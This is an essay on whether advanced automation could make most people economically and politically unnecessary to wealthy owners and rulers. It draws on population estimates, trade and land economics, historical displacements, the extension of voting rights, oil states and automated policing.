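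The model can't show whether owners could supply each other, because it assumes they are too few to matter as buyers. Ordinary workers also stay employed in the model, so it is a better guide to narrow automation than to human-level AI. Its bleakest result depends on monopoly. In the example, if competition pushed the price down to $5, workers could buy 20 goods without any tax or payment.

Frase expects a similar failure for a simpler reason. Even if a basic income would benefit owners as a class, each of them would prefer the others to pay for it.

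### How many people a self-sufficient group needs

In the best-known estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010), the science-fiction writer Charles Stross put the minimum population needed to maintain today's technology at between 100 million and one billion. He thought civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists. A speciality of only 500 people has to train about 20 new ones a year, plus future trainers and replacements for dropouts. In reply, the economist Tyler Cowen guessed that a world of one billion people, mostly from rich countries, would be about 15 percent poorer than today's.

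In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* (2025), the economist John Quiggin used trade to estimate how many people would be enough. Trade is only about a fifth of American output, so he started with 400 million Americans and added 100 million people abroad who produce for them and another 100 million who supply those producers, for a total of 600 million. The United States has about 340 million people, which proportionally lowers the estimate to about 510 million. By this reasoning either population would be enough, but the minimum could be far smaller. One commenter bet that 500,000 to one million people could manage with the right automation.

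These are all guesses, and they differ mostly because people make different assumptions about how much work machines can do. Counts of workers by occupation can make those assumptions explicit. The figures below are rounded from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2023 survey of American employers, which leaves out the self-employed.

| Work that machines do poorly | Employees |
|---|---|
| Construction and mining | 6 million |
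| Installation, maintenance and repair | 6 million |
| Doctors, nurses and other health professionals | 9 million |
| Care aides and other health support | 7 million |
| Engineers, architects, scientists and their technicians | 4 million |
| Total | 32 million |

If machines did all other work, including driving, cooking, teaching and management, there would still be about one worker for every ten residents. That would go far beyond today's narrow automation. The workers and their families would need supplying too, and the United States has about 2.2 residents for every employee. At today's average American standard of living, 100,000 owners would then need about 12,000 workers, or 27,000 people including families. If each owner used ten times as much of this labour as an average person, both numbers would be ten times higher.

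But 12,000 people could not master everything the group needs. With 500 people in each speciality, as in Stross's example, they could cover 24. For a small group, the number of different skills matters more than the amount of work:

| Specialities that need people | People in each | Workers | Including families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20 | 100,000 | 220,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 million | 2.2 million |
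| 100,000 | 500 | 50 million | 110 million |

The last row is close to Stross's lower limit. The first row is below the commenter's range and leaves so few people in each speciality that a couple of retirements and a bad accident could do lasting damage.

#### Chips

The first row seems too low, judging by computer chips. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, report that making a chip typically takes as many as 300 inputs and more than 50 classes of machine, most of which contain hundreds of subsystems such as lasers and optics. If each class had 200 subsystems, there would be 10,000. Even if nine tenths of them were shared or easy to make, the remaining 1,000 and the 300 inputs would require about 1,300 specialities. At 100 people each, that is 130,000 workers for one industry. The American chip industry directly employed nearly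 250,000 people in 2021, and it did only part of the work of making chips.

No country makes all of its own chips. Varas and colleagues count more than 50 points in the supply chain where one region has over 65 percent of the world market. McKinsey's *Creating a thriving chemical semiconductor supply chain in America* estimates that American suppliers can't provide enough of about 60 percent of the materials and chemicals that an expanding domestic industry would need. The industry association SEMI (2025) calls complete self-sufficiency "economically impractical". SEMI's claim is mostly about cost, and chip companies that sell worldwide have an interest in open trade.

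A very rich group might be able to afford to supply itself. Varas and colleagues estimate that making every region self-sufficient in chips would have required at least $1 trillion in extra investment and raised chip prices by 35 to 65 percent. The richest 1 percent of Americans could pay for that investment with less than 2 percent of their wealth. But much of this wealth consists of shares in companies that sell to everyone else, so it would shrink as the group cut itself off. Hiring enough specialists could be harder than raising the money.

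The group could also store a large supply of chips, since they are small and keep for years. Or it could use older designs, which are easier to make and good enough for many industrial robots.

#### Medicines

Medicines are harder to store because most expire within a few years. The World Health Organization lists about 500 as essential. Making them takes few workers per pill, but a small group would need only a little of each. If one person in a hundred took a certain tablet daily, a group of 100,000 would use 365,000 tablets a year, which a large industrial press can make in a few hours. Then somebody would have to clean the equipment, set it up for the next drug and test the result. A small group would face this problem with nearly everything it made.

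Testing new medicines also requires patients. If a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a trial needs 1,000 volunteers, every patient in a population of one million would have to take part. A smaller group could keep using its existing drugs, but it would need patients from outside the group to develop better ones.

#### What the arithmetic implies

Isolation might also make skills disappear. Crooked Timber's *The Tasmania Effect* (2010) connects Stross's question to work by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson on small populations that lose skills. The title refers to a disputed theory that Tasmanians gave up several kinds of tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. One commenter thought a group could relearn any skill as long as it kept its records. Another reported that most of Stross's readers disagreed, because written instructions leave out what only a living expert can show.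 Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to coach people through wearable cameras, which could teach some of what written instructions leave out and so reduce the number of people each speciality needs.

About two million people, the middle row of the table, is a plausible guess for very advanced narrow automation. Nobody has counted the specialities, so the guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

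That minimum hardly depends on how many owners there are. The 400 richest Americans would each need about 5,500 other people. The richest 1 percent, around 3.4 million people, could fill many of the jobs themselves, but they could then no longer live off their wealth without working.

Two million people are also less than 1 percent of the American population, so owners could stop needing almost everyone long before they could manage without other people entirely. They would still have to attract and keep the right specialists, and maintain the schools and hospitals that the specialists' families use.

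### Enclaves that exist today

Próspera is a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán with its own business laws and low taxes. Próspera (2026) counted 2,399 residents in March 2026, but only 255 lived there. The rest were "e-residents", who can use its legal system from abroad. In *Honduras Próspera v Republic of Honduras* (2022), a letter to the government, the company's lawyers at White & Case wrote that the zone had created hundreds of construction, maintenance and office jobs. It had almost 400 residents at the time, including e-residents. So even this small community probably had about as many workers as people living in it, though some may have been both. A settlement of 255 people also has to buy its cement, medicines and computers from outside.

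Its legal position depends on outsiders too. Honduras repealed the law behind the zone in 2022, and the company responded with a claim for up to $10.8 billion, which *World Report 2026; Honduras* (2026) puts at roughly 60 percent of the country's 2026 budget. The company is relying on arbitration through ICSID, a World Bank institution for disputes between investors and governments. Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but a new president signed the ICSID convention again in March 2026, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026).

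Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, on the Persian Gulf, show how much labour a wealthy minority can use. They have roughly eight foreign residents for every citizen. These foreigners build towers, drive taxis, nurse the sick and clean houses. Many of them serve tourists, export industries or each other, so the ratio exaggerates how many people each citizen needs. The ratio is also weak evidence of how few workers an automated enclave would need, because Gulf employers can hire migrants cheaply and have little reason to buy machines.

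Both countries import most of their food. When Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land border in 2017, a Qatari company flew in thousands of dairy cows, and the country was soon producing enough fresh milk for itself. The milking equipment and most of the workers also came from abroad. Qatar could replace its neighbours' milk quickly because it had money and other countries were still willing to sell to it.

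## What would happen to the people left outside

If a wealthy group no longer needed most other people, those people might carry on as before. Computer Weekly's *Want a 200% pay rise?* argues that even if the owners kept everything their robots made, everyone else would still have today's skills and wants. They could grow food, build houses and cut hair for one another, so they "cannot be worse off than today".

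*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a formal version. If a few workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce everything the old way and earn the old wage. If wages outside the zone had fallen below that level, the move would raise the country's total output. But in a competitive economy nobody can raise output just by moving workers around, because someone would already have done it for profit. Workers' total wages therefore can't fall below their old level. Restrepo assumes AI that can do all work, but the argument applies to weaker machines too.

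### Trading with someone who is better at everything

The outsiders might do better still by trading with the owners. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Each gains by concentrating on the goods it can make while giving up less of other goods than its partner would, which is called its comparative advantage.

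| | Food per hour | Cloth per hour | Food given up for each piece of cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 2 kg | 1 piece | 2 kg |
| Owner's machine | 10 kg | 20 pieces | 0.5 kg |

An outsider who spends five hours a day growing food and five making cloth produces 10 kg of food and 5 pieces of cloth. If a kilogram of food trades for one piece of cloth, the outsider can spend all ten hours growing 20 kg of food, sell half of it, and end the day with 10 kg of food and 10 pieces of cloth. The owner gains too, because the machine makes those 10 pieces in half an hour and would have needed an hour to grow the 10 kg of food the owner gets in return.

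The same reasoning can apply to human-level AI if there is a limit on how much of it can run at once. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026) describes a unit of computing power that could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering worth $2,000. Although a human doctor's appointment is worth only $200, the owner would use the computing power for engineering and leave the patient to the doctor. Smith adds that this protects people only if the limit on AI doesn't also apply to them. A shortage of chips would protect them, but a shortage of energy would not, because people need energy too.

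Comparative advantage also doesn't determine how well anyone lives. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that it doesn't determine wages or the number of jobs. An outsider who produced a tenth as much of both goods would have the same comparative advantage in food but might starve.

### What the outsiders would have to keep

Both arguments depend on the outsiders still having what they worked with before, but they could lose much of their equipment. The richest tenth of Americans own nearly three quarters of household wealth, so if they withdrew with their property, the other nine tenths would have about a quarter of the capital. In the small economy used earlier, where owners receive 40 percent of income, that would cut the other nine tenths' income by about 16 percent, assuming everyone earns the same wage. The loss is fairly small because they would no longer share their output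 with the owners. But much of what the nine tenths own is housing. If they kept only 7 percent of the capital, which is their portion of the company stock that households own, they would lose 43 percent of their income. They could rebuild their capital over time by saving.

The size of the outsiders' market would be less of a problem. By the rough estimate in the previous section, about two million people might cover all the specialities that advanced production needs, and there would be hundreds of millions of outsiders. They could support their own chip plants and drug factories if enough specialists stayed with them. But the owners would most want to hire those same specialists, and there may not be enough people with the rarest skills for both groups.

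The outsiders would also need the freedom to trade. A government that served the owners could stop the outsiders from copying patented machines or charge them heavily for using ports and roads.

Land is the hardest shortage to fix, because people can't create more of it by saving. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument about the AI-free zone fails if production needs other scarce inputs, because the zone would have to compete for them.

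### When machines need the same land

The trading example left out land, in effect assuming there was more of it than anyone wanted. Now suppose the outsider farms a rented plot that machine owners want to cover with solar panels. The landlord rents to whoever pays more, so the outsider has to match the machine owners' offer. In the table, the outsider tries to keep 10 kg of food a day and spends anything left on cloth.

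| Daily rent | Food left after rent | Food eaten | Cloth bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 kg | 10 kg | 10 pieces |
| 5 kg | 15 kg | 10 kg | 5 pieces |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | 10 kg | None |
| 15 kg | 5 kg | 5 kg | None |

At a rent of 5 kg, the outsider has the same standard of living as before the machines were introduced. Above that, the rent exceeds the gains from trade. Giving up trade wouldn't help, because the outsider would still need the rented plot to grow food. At a rent of 10 kg, the outsider spends five of the ten working hours paying the landlord. The other five yield 10 kg of food and leave no time to make cloth.

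Food would probably become more expensive as farmland disappeared, which would help an outsider who sells it. If a kilogram of food bought two pieces of cloth instead of one, the outsider could pay up to 7.5 kg in rent before falling below the old standard of living.

An outsider who owned the plot, however, could let it to the machine owners at a rent of 15 kg, stop working and still have the old 10 kg of food and 5 pieces of cloth. Restrepo notes that the total income from wages and land would still rise, and writes that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But many people own only their labour and no land.

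Some of this competition is already happening. American solar developers often offer landowners $500 to $2,000 per acre per year, while cropland rents for about $160 on average. Smith gives the example of the Colorado River, where large farms use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. Data centres have begun to raise electricity prices. On PJM, a power grid that serves about 67 million Americans, the price paid to power stations for being available rose from $29 to $270 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2025. The grid's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to data centres, or about $140 per person.

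But machines would have to multiply many times over before they used up the land. Generating all of today's American electricity with solar panels would take roughly 13 million acres, an area equal to 1.5 percent of the country's farmland. If narrow automation tripled output and electricity use, the panels would take between 4 and 5 percent. If electricity use rose to 100 times today's level, they would take more than all of the country's farmland.

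### Could wages fall below what people need to live?

In the Epoch AI essay *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that scarce inputs could eventually push wages below the cost of staying alive. Barnett puts the chance at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

The argument starts from a standard model of production:

output = A × labour^a × capital^b × land^c

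where A is total factor productivity and the three exponents add up to one. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. As an illustration, let a be 0.6, b be 0.3 and c be 0.1. The amount of land stays fixed, and labour includes AI workers.

| What grows | Change in wages if A stays the same | Rise in A that would keep wages steady |
|---|---|---|
| Labour, 10-fold | −60% | +151% |
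| Labour and capital, 10-fold | −21% | +26% |
| Labour and capital, 1,000-fold | −50% | +100% |

The case in the first row could happen if companies added AI workers much faster than anyone could build factories and railways. The other two rows show the long-run problem of scarce land, which fairly modest technical progress would outweigh. Barnett accepts that wages could rise for many years after human-level AI arrives.

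The long-run pessimism therefore depends on progress running out. Barnett calculates that productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This calculation is a good reason to think progress must slow eventually, but a weak reason to expect that within a century. The two-in-three figure is a guess, as Barnett says, and the model doesn't produce it.

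The argument depends on human-level AI for two reasons. First, adding a machine has the same effect as adding a worker only if the machine can do any job. Second, human-level AI removes the old floor under wages. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and employers had to compete for those who were left. If AI can fill every vacancy, wages can fall as low as the cost of running the AI. A commenter on Maxwell Tabarrok's *What about the horses* imagines AI that outperforms the best humans on 10 watts of power, while a human body needs about 100.

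With narrow automation, some jobs would still need people, and more machines would usually make those jobs more valuable. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) proves that new technology raises the average wage if machines don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods, the interest rate stays constant, markets remain competitive, and doubling all inputs doubles output. Even if machines become relatively more expensive, at least one group of workers gains. But the paper adds that if another input became scarce, such as a rare metal needed for robots, the owners of that input might receive the benefits instead of workers.

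Without human-level AI, a weaker conclusion still holds: narrow automation could make some groups poorer, especially people who do replaceable work and rent their homes. Jeffrey Sachs and colleagues show in a model that more productive robots can lower wages and leave all later generations worse off. This is most likely when people put little weight on the future and robot-made goods closely resemble goods made by people. However, AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers do better if the machines that replace them are far superior. This is the earlier point about so-so technologies.

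### Tenants and sheep

The Highland Clearances show what can happen to people who live off land they don't own. In the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Scottish landlords evicted small farmers to make room for large sheep farms, which paid more rent. The best-known evictions took place on the Countess of Sutherland's estate, mostly between 1807 and 1821. Karl Marx wrote in *Capital* that 15,000 people had to leave and that 131,000 sheep had replaced them by 1825. Some later estimates of the number evicted are much lower.

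The estate's managers moved many families to small coastal plots, about two acres each in Marx's account, and expected them to live partly by fishing. So the county's population hardly changed, going from about 23,000 in 1801 to 24,000 in 1821. But people on these plots depended heavily on potatoes. When blight destroyed the crop in 1846, much of the Highlands needed charity or government relief to survive, and in the 1850s an emigration society helped nearly 5,000 people move to Australia.

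The Highland tenants still had their skills and could trade with each other. They lost the land because distant wool mills had made it more valuable without tenants on it. No machine had to do a tenant's work as well as the tenant did, so narrow automation could cause the same kind of loss. But the evicted tenants could look for work in Glasgow or Canada, where employers needed people. Narrow automation would leave some places like that, but human-level AI might not.

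### Horses and engines

Engines replaced most working horses within a few decades. The United States had more than 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, canals had earlier let each horse move far more goods, but trade grew so much that demand for horses held up or increased. Railways later put directly competing coach services out of business, yet the number of American horses kept growing for decades. A long period of rising demand for human labour is therefore weak evidence that the demand will last.

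Horses also competed with people for land. Around 1915 they ate the crops from about a quarter of America's harvested land, or roughly 3.5 acres per animal. Once tractors could pull the ploughs, farmers could use that land to feed people. Smith thinks space for stables in cities and the work of looking after horses mattered more than farmland, since food was getting cheaper.

Tabarrok argues that people are in a better position than horses were. Engines beat horses by about the same factor at every job, so horses had nothing to specialise in, whereas AI is much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others. People can also use new technology, which horses couldn't. Several commenters reply that buyers will choose the engine whenever it is cheaper, so if it is cheaper for every job, it doesn't matter that its advantage varies. They add that factories can make engines much faster than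 horses can breed. These replies are strong if machines can do everything, but narrow automation leaves some jobs that no machine can do.

People also own the machines and decide what to buy. Albrecht, in an essay quoted in *AI and the future of labor demand* (2026), points out that demand for human labour would reach zero only if none of the money people spent went to human workers anywhere in the supply chain. Some people will probably always pay for human actors, athletes and companions, but that may not create enough jobs. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer horses than they kept before the car.

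### Indigenous societies under colonial rule

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers a worst case in which human-level AI makes most people unnecessary to the elite, and calls the colonial devastation of indigenous societies its closest precedent. Colonial governments took land and children, and suppressed hunting, rituals and local political institutions. Many communities then found it hard to continue their old way of life or join the new economy. Carvalho fears that AI could cause a similar loss of skills. Young people might stop learning what machines do better, and the next generation would have fewer skilled adults to learn from.

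Carvalho gives no figures for these losses, but researchers have measured similar ones on the Great Plains of North America. In the late nineteenth century, hunters killed nearly all of the bison there in little more than a decade. *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes on the Great Plains* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2024) compares Native American nations that had relied on bison with others that hadn't. People in the bison-reliant nations had been among the tallest in the world, but those born after the slaughter lost that entire height advantage. By the early twentieth century, child mortality in these nations was 16 percentage points higher than in the others. Their incomes are still about 25 percent lower.

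Many communities lost their land as well. Native American landholdings in the United States shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, after Congress divided tribal land into individual plots and opened much of the rest to settlers. In Canada, some First Nations on the prairies took up commercial farming, but from 1881 the government required them to get a permit before selling their crops. For several years from 1889, officials also pressed them to use hand tools instead of machinery.

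These indigenous nations had economies that worked for a very long time, until other people took their land and animals and restricted their trade. The reassuring argument depends on the assumption that such losses won't happen. But the comparison with automation is loose, because epidemics also killed a large part of the indigenous population and colonists conquered much of the land by force. People displaced by machines would start out with citizenship, property rights and modern medicine.

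### When displaced people ended up better off

The Industrial Revolution moved far more people off the land than the Clearances did, and most of their descendants became richer. Carvalho reports that between 1700 and 1840 the share of British men working in agriculture fell from 61 to 29 percent, while the share in industry rose from 19 to 47 percent. The gains took a long time to reach workers. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Robert Allen calculates that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose only 12 percent. For the rest of the century, wages grew faster than output.

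Cheaper goods were part of the later improvement. Railways and steamships brought American grain to Britain, and the price of wheat fell by more than half between the early 1870s and 1894. Many farm workers lost their jobs and landlords lost rent, but bread became cheaper and there were jobs in the towns. The technology gave British consumers access to more land instead of competing with them for it. Consumers also gain more when sellers compete. Computer Weekly cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that consumers receive about 97 percent of the value of innovations, but that share would be lower if a few firms controlled the machines.

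Emigration helped those who left and many who stayed. *Convergence in the Age of Mass Migration* (Taylor and Williamson, 1997) estimates that by 1910 emigration had raised wages in Ireland by about a third, because employers had fewer workers to choose from.

Public transfers can support people even when their work loses much of its market value. After German reunification in 1990, most East German factories could not compete with western ones, and employment in the east fell by about a third within a few years. Average incomes there still rose, because western taxpayers paid for much of the region's pensions, unemployment benefits and public investment. In the early 1990s these transfers were worth between a third and a half of the region's output. East Germans had the same right to vote as the taxpayers who supported them, while almost none of the tenants in Sutherland could vote.

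## Whether people keep political power when they are less needed

People whom machines displace can use their votes to demand a share of what the machines produce. The last worry in the chain is that they have those votes only because elites needed them. The argument has four steps:

1. Governments and elites needed ordinary people to do the work, pay taxes and fight wars.
2. Because people could refuse, they got something in return, including the vote, schools and pensions.
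3. Automation provides goods, revenue and military force with fewer people.
4. People with less to refuse can demand less, and elites may take back what they conceded.

*When the Robots Rise* (The National Interest, 2016), an early essay on this question, argues that the rich feared democracy for most of history. They came to accept it when they needed educated workers and large armies, and when a broad middle class made heavy redistribution unlikely. Automation could remove all three reasons for accepting it.

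### The vote as a concession

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that rich elites gave poor people the vote, even though the poor would use it to tax them, because they feared revolution and could not prevent one with promises of money. Poor people can threaten a revolt only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war. The elite can offer them money then, but has no reason to keep paying once the danger passes. The vote is harder to take back, so it makes the promise of future payments believable.

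Suppose workers earn $10,000 a year each. Payments from the rich would raise this to $18,000, but a revolution would raise it to only $15,000 because the fighting would destroy much of the country's wealth. Workers get the payments every year if they have the vote, and otherwise only in years when they could revolt.

| Years in which workers could revolt | Average income without the vote | What the elite does |
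|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | Concedes nothing |
| 1 in 10 | $10,800 | Extends the vote |
| 7 in 10 | $15,600 | Pays, and keeps power |

If workers can revolt in one year out of ten, occasional payments leave them worse off than a revolution would, so only the vote will satisfy them. If they can revolt in seven years out of ten, the payments are frequent enough that the elite can avoid sharing power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this difference to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

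British history fits the theory fairly well. Riots preceded the voting reforms of 1832 and 1867, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted to "prevent the necessity of revolution". The riots are better evidence than the speech, since Grey was trying to win over a nervous elite. Rival explanations are that the elite's values changed, that political factions wanted new supporters, or that the middle class forced reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women.

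In this theory, people's ability to revolt protects them, whether or not anyone needs their work. Automation that made a country more unequal would make revolution more tempting, because there would be more to seize. The elite would then have to concede more, unless the same technology made revolt hopeless. But inequality also makes democracy more expensive for the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (1999) that this gives elites a motive for a coup, so very unequal countries may swing between democracy and dictatorship.

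### Mass armies and the right to vote

Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, because it had to carry its food or take it from the land it crossed. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected army sizes for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war. They shrank after about 1970, when guided missiles made precise strikes from a distance possible. The evidence is stronger for railways than for missiles, because governments rarely built more track just to prepare for war.

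In *War and Endogenous Democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) explain why a country that needs a mass army might extend the right to vote. A government can conscript men but can't easily make them fight hard. An elite that fears defeat may therefore promise its soldiers a share of the country's income, and may also give them the vote if they wouldn't believe the promise alone.

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested the connection in countries where some men still could not vote. The table shows the estimated chance that a country would extend the vote to more men in a given year.

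| | In peacetime | In wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

These figures rest on only 47 extensions of the vote. Armies rarely conscripted women, and conscription did not make separate extensions of the vote to women more likely, which suggests that military service itself mattered. But conscription didn't make countries more likely to become full democracies or less likely to have coups. The German Empire conscripted men and let them vote from 1871, yet the parliament they elected could not appoint ministers.

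Mass war also seems to have raised taxes on the rich. According to a book by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, reviewed in Hemel's *Taxation as Compensation*, the average top income tax rate rose between 1913 and 1920 from 4 to 63 percent in countries that mobilised for the First World War, and from 10 to 17 percent in others. Scheve and Stasavage's *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) found no systematic link between universal suffrage and large increases in progressive taxation in the absence of war. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, which predicts that extending the vote leads to redistribution, although governments can also redistribute through schools and pensions.

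Scheve and Stasavage think mass war raised taxes on the rich because people argued that if the state conscripts young men, fairness requires it to conscript wealth too. Hemel suggests that ordinary people's bargaining power may be a better explanation, because armies needed far more soldiers than the rich could supply. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, find that mass war had this effect only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it, which also suggests that power mattered.

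Most rich countries no longer need mass armies. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945, nearly 9 percent of its population. Today it has about 1.3 million on active duty, or 0.4 percent, and it ended conscription in 1973. Nobody lost the vote as a result, but taxes on the rich did fall. The top federal income tax rate stayed above 90 percent for a decade after the Korean War, then fell from 91 percent in the early 1960s to 37 percent today.

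### States that live on oil

A rentier state gets most of its money from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people's work. It is the closest existing example of a government that doesn't need taxpayers. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviews the research and concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. *The Oil Curse* (Ross, 2012) reports that oil states are 50 percent more likely than other states to have autocratic rulers.

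Comparing countries can be misleading, because a weak state may fail both to develop other industries and to become democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found that countries did not tend to become less democratic as they relied more on natural resources. In some tests, resources seemed to help democracy.

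Andersen and Ross reply that looking at the long period as a whole obscures a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Many governments then nationalised the industry and prices soared, so rulers received far more money. Using the same data, they find that oil hindered moves to democracy after this change but not before it. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) provides further support. However, many oil autocracies are in the Middle East and North Africa, where other features of the region's history may explain part of the pattern. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil strengthens rulers mainly when they control the profits, and the same might be true of machines.

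Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays about AI, quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010, and the president's small circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats of revolt, which pushed Oman's ruler to build a welfare state. Omanis got public services without much political power, like the workers in the example who could revolt in seven years out of ten.

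Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service with little corruption before it found oil in 1969, so voters could influence what happened to the money. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway offers only limited reassurance, though, because its government still depends on people who work and pay taxes. Oil provides about 30 percent of the government's revenue, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

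### From oil to AI

Binder argues that full automation could make every state like a petrostate if it ended governments' need for taxpayers and soldiers. Machines would bring in the revenue and build the weapons.

*The Intelligence Curse* applies the same reasoning to public services. A school partly pays for itself today because educated people earn more and pay more tax. If AI did all the work, parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have no financial reason to hire them. Drago and Laine propose that one warning sign would be governments relying on AI companies for revenue as heavily as oil states rely on oil. For comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

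Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken citizens more than oil does. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to staff their ministries and armies. But machines might be harder than oil for one ruler to control. A government can seize an oil field fairly easily, while machines would at first belong to many companies. Their owners would want courts that protect them from the government, though they might not care whether everyone else could vote.

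A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* doubts that such an order would be stable. The commenter argues that AI that could run every company could also create military, chemical or biological threats, which would leave many groups competing with systems they barely understood. Like Binder's claim, this objection is about human-level AI.

### How many people it takes to use force

In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informants, together about one for every 59 residents. Cameras, phone records and software can now do much of that work. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. So narrow automation already helps rulers control people, but it doesn't make protest impossible. In November 2022, people in many Chinese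 cities protested against pandemic restrictions despite the cameras, and the government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks.

Stopping a crowd takes more people than watching one, and those people may refuse to act. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces sent to stop them did not intervene. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns against governments and foreign occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for violent ones. One reason they give is that soldiers and officials are more likely to change sides when protesters are peaceful. Weapons that needed no human operators would weaken nonviolent protest by removing the chance that the people sent to stop it would refuse or change sides.

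Armies that use drones still need many people. In March 2025, The New York Times quoted a Ukrainian parliamentarian's estimate that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties in the war with Russia. Yet both armies were recruiting tens of thousands of people a month. Drones needed pilots and repair crews, and infantry had to hold ground. Controlling a city also takes people to search buildings, make arrests and guard prisoners.

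With narrow automation, a ruler could probably manage with fewer soldiers and informants, but would still need operators, mechanics, programmers, officers and suppliers. A small group is cheaper to pay well and easier to watch, but it can conspire more easily, and each member can do more damage. The risk of a popular revolt might therefore fall while the risk of a coup rises.

### Why people might keep their power

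Pensioners show that voters can do well without being needed as workers or soldiers. About three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with about half of those under 25, and the United States spends around 5 percent of its output on public pensions. Younger voters have reason to support these pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. They might be less generous towards people their own age who lost their jobs to machines.

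Political institutions can also weaken while everyone keeps the vote. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* that America in the 1950s and 1960s, with its low inequality, progressive taxes and strict regulation, would probably have contained much of the harm from AI. Today a few billionaires have enormous political influence, which makes the same technology more dangerous.

Trammell and Patel see another reason for hope in people's ability to disrupt society, which can give them power even if they are not needed in production. They expect AI to let more people cause serious harm, and they think a society could deliberately keep enough of this ability spread widely to give everyone a say, much as people took up exercise when their jobs no longer kept them fit. They concede that a robot army would make revolts much easier to suppress. The power to cause harm also favours those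 most willing to use it, including terrorists, and gives governments a reason to watch everyone more closely.

Strikes are a less dangerous way to disrupt an economy. A later book by Acemoglu and Robinson, which Cochrane quotes, lists them with demonstrations and riots among the threats that can force an elite to make concessions. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers struck for three days and won a 62 percent pay rise over six years. Their new contract also limits automation at the ports. But when about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the government fired more than 11,000 of them and kept planes flying with supervisors, military controllers and nonstrikers. Even essential workers have little power if their employer can replace them quickly. Repair technicians whom no machine could replace might also bargain only for themselves, as the dockworkers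 did, which would leave displaced machine loaders no better off.

The historian Turchin argues that angry workers rarely overthrow a government unless they have leaders, who are often educated people unable to find elite jobs. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010, and AI could take over much of lawyers' work. If Turchin is right, AI that replaces lawyers could be more destabilising than robots that replace factory workers. The current order would then be less secure, but displaced people would not necessarily gain power afterwards.

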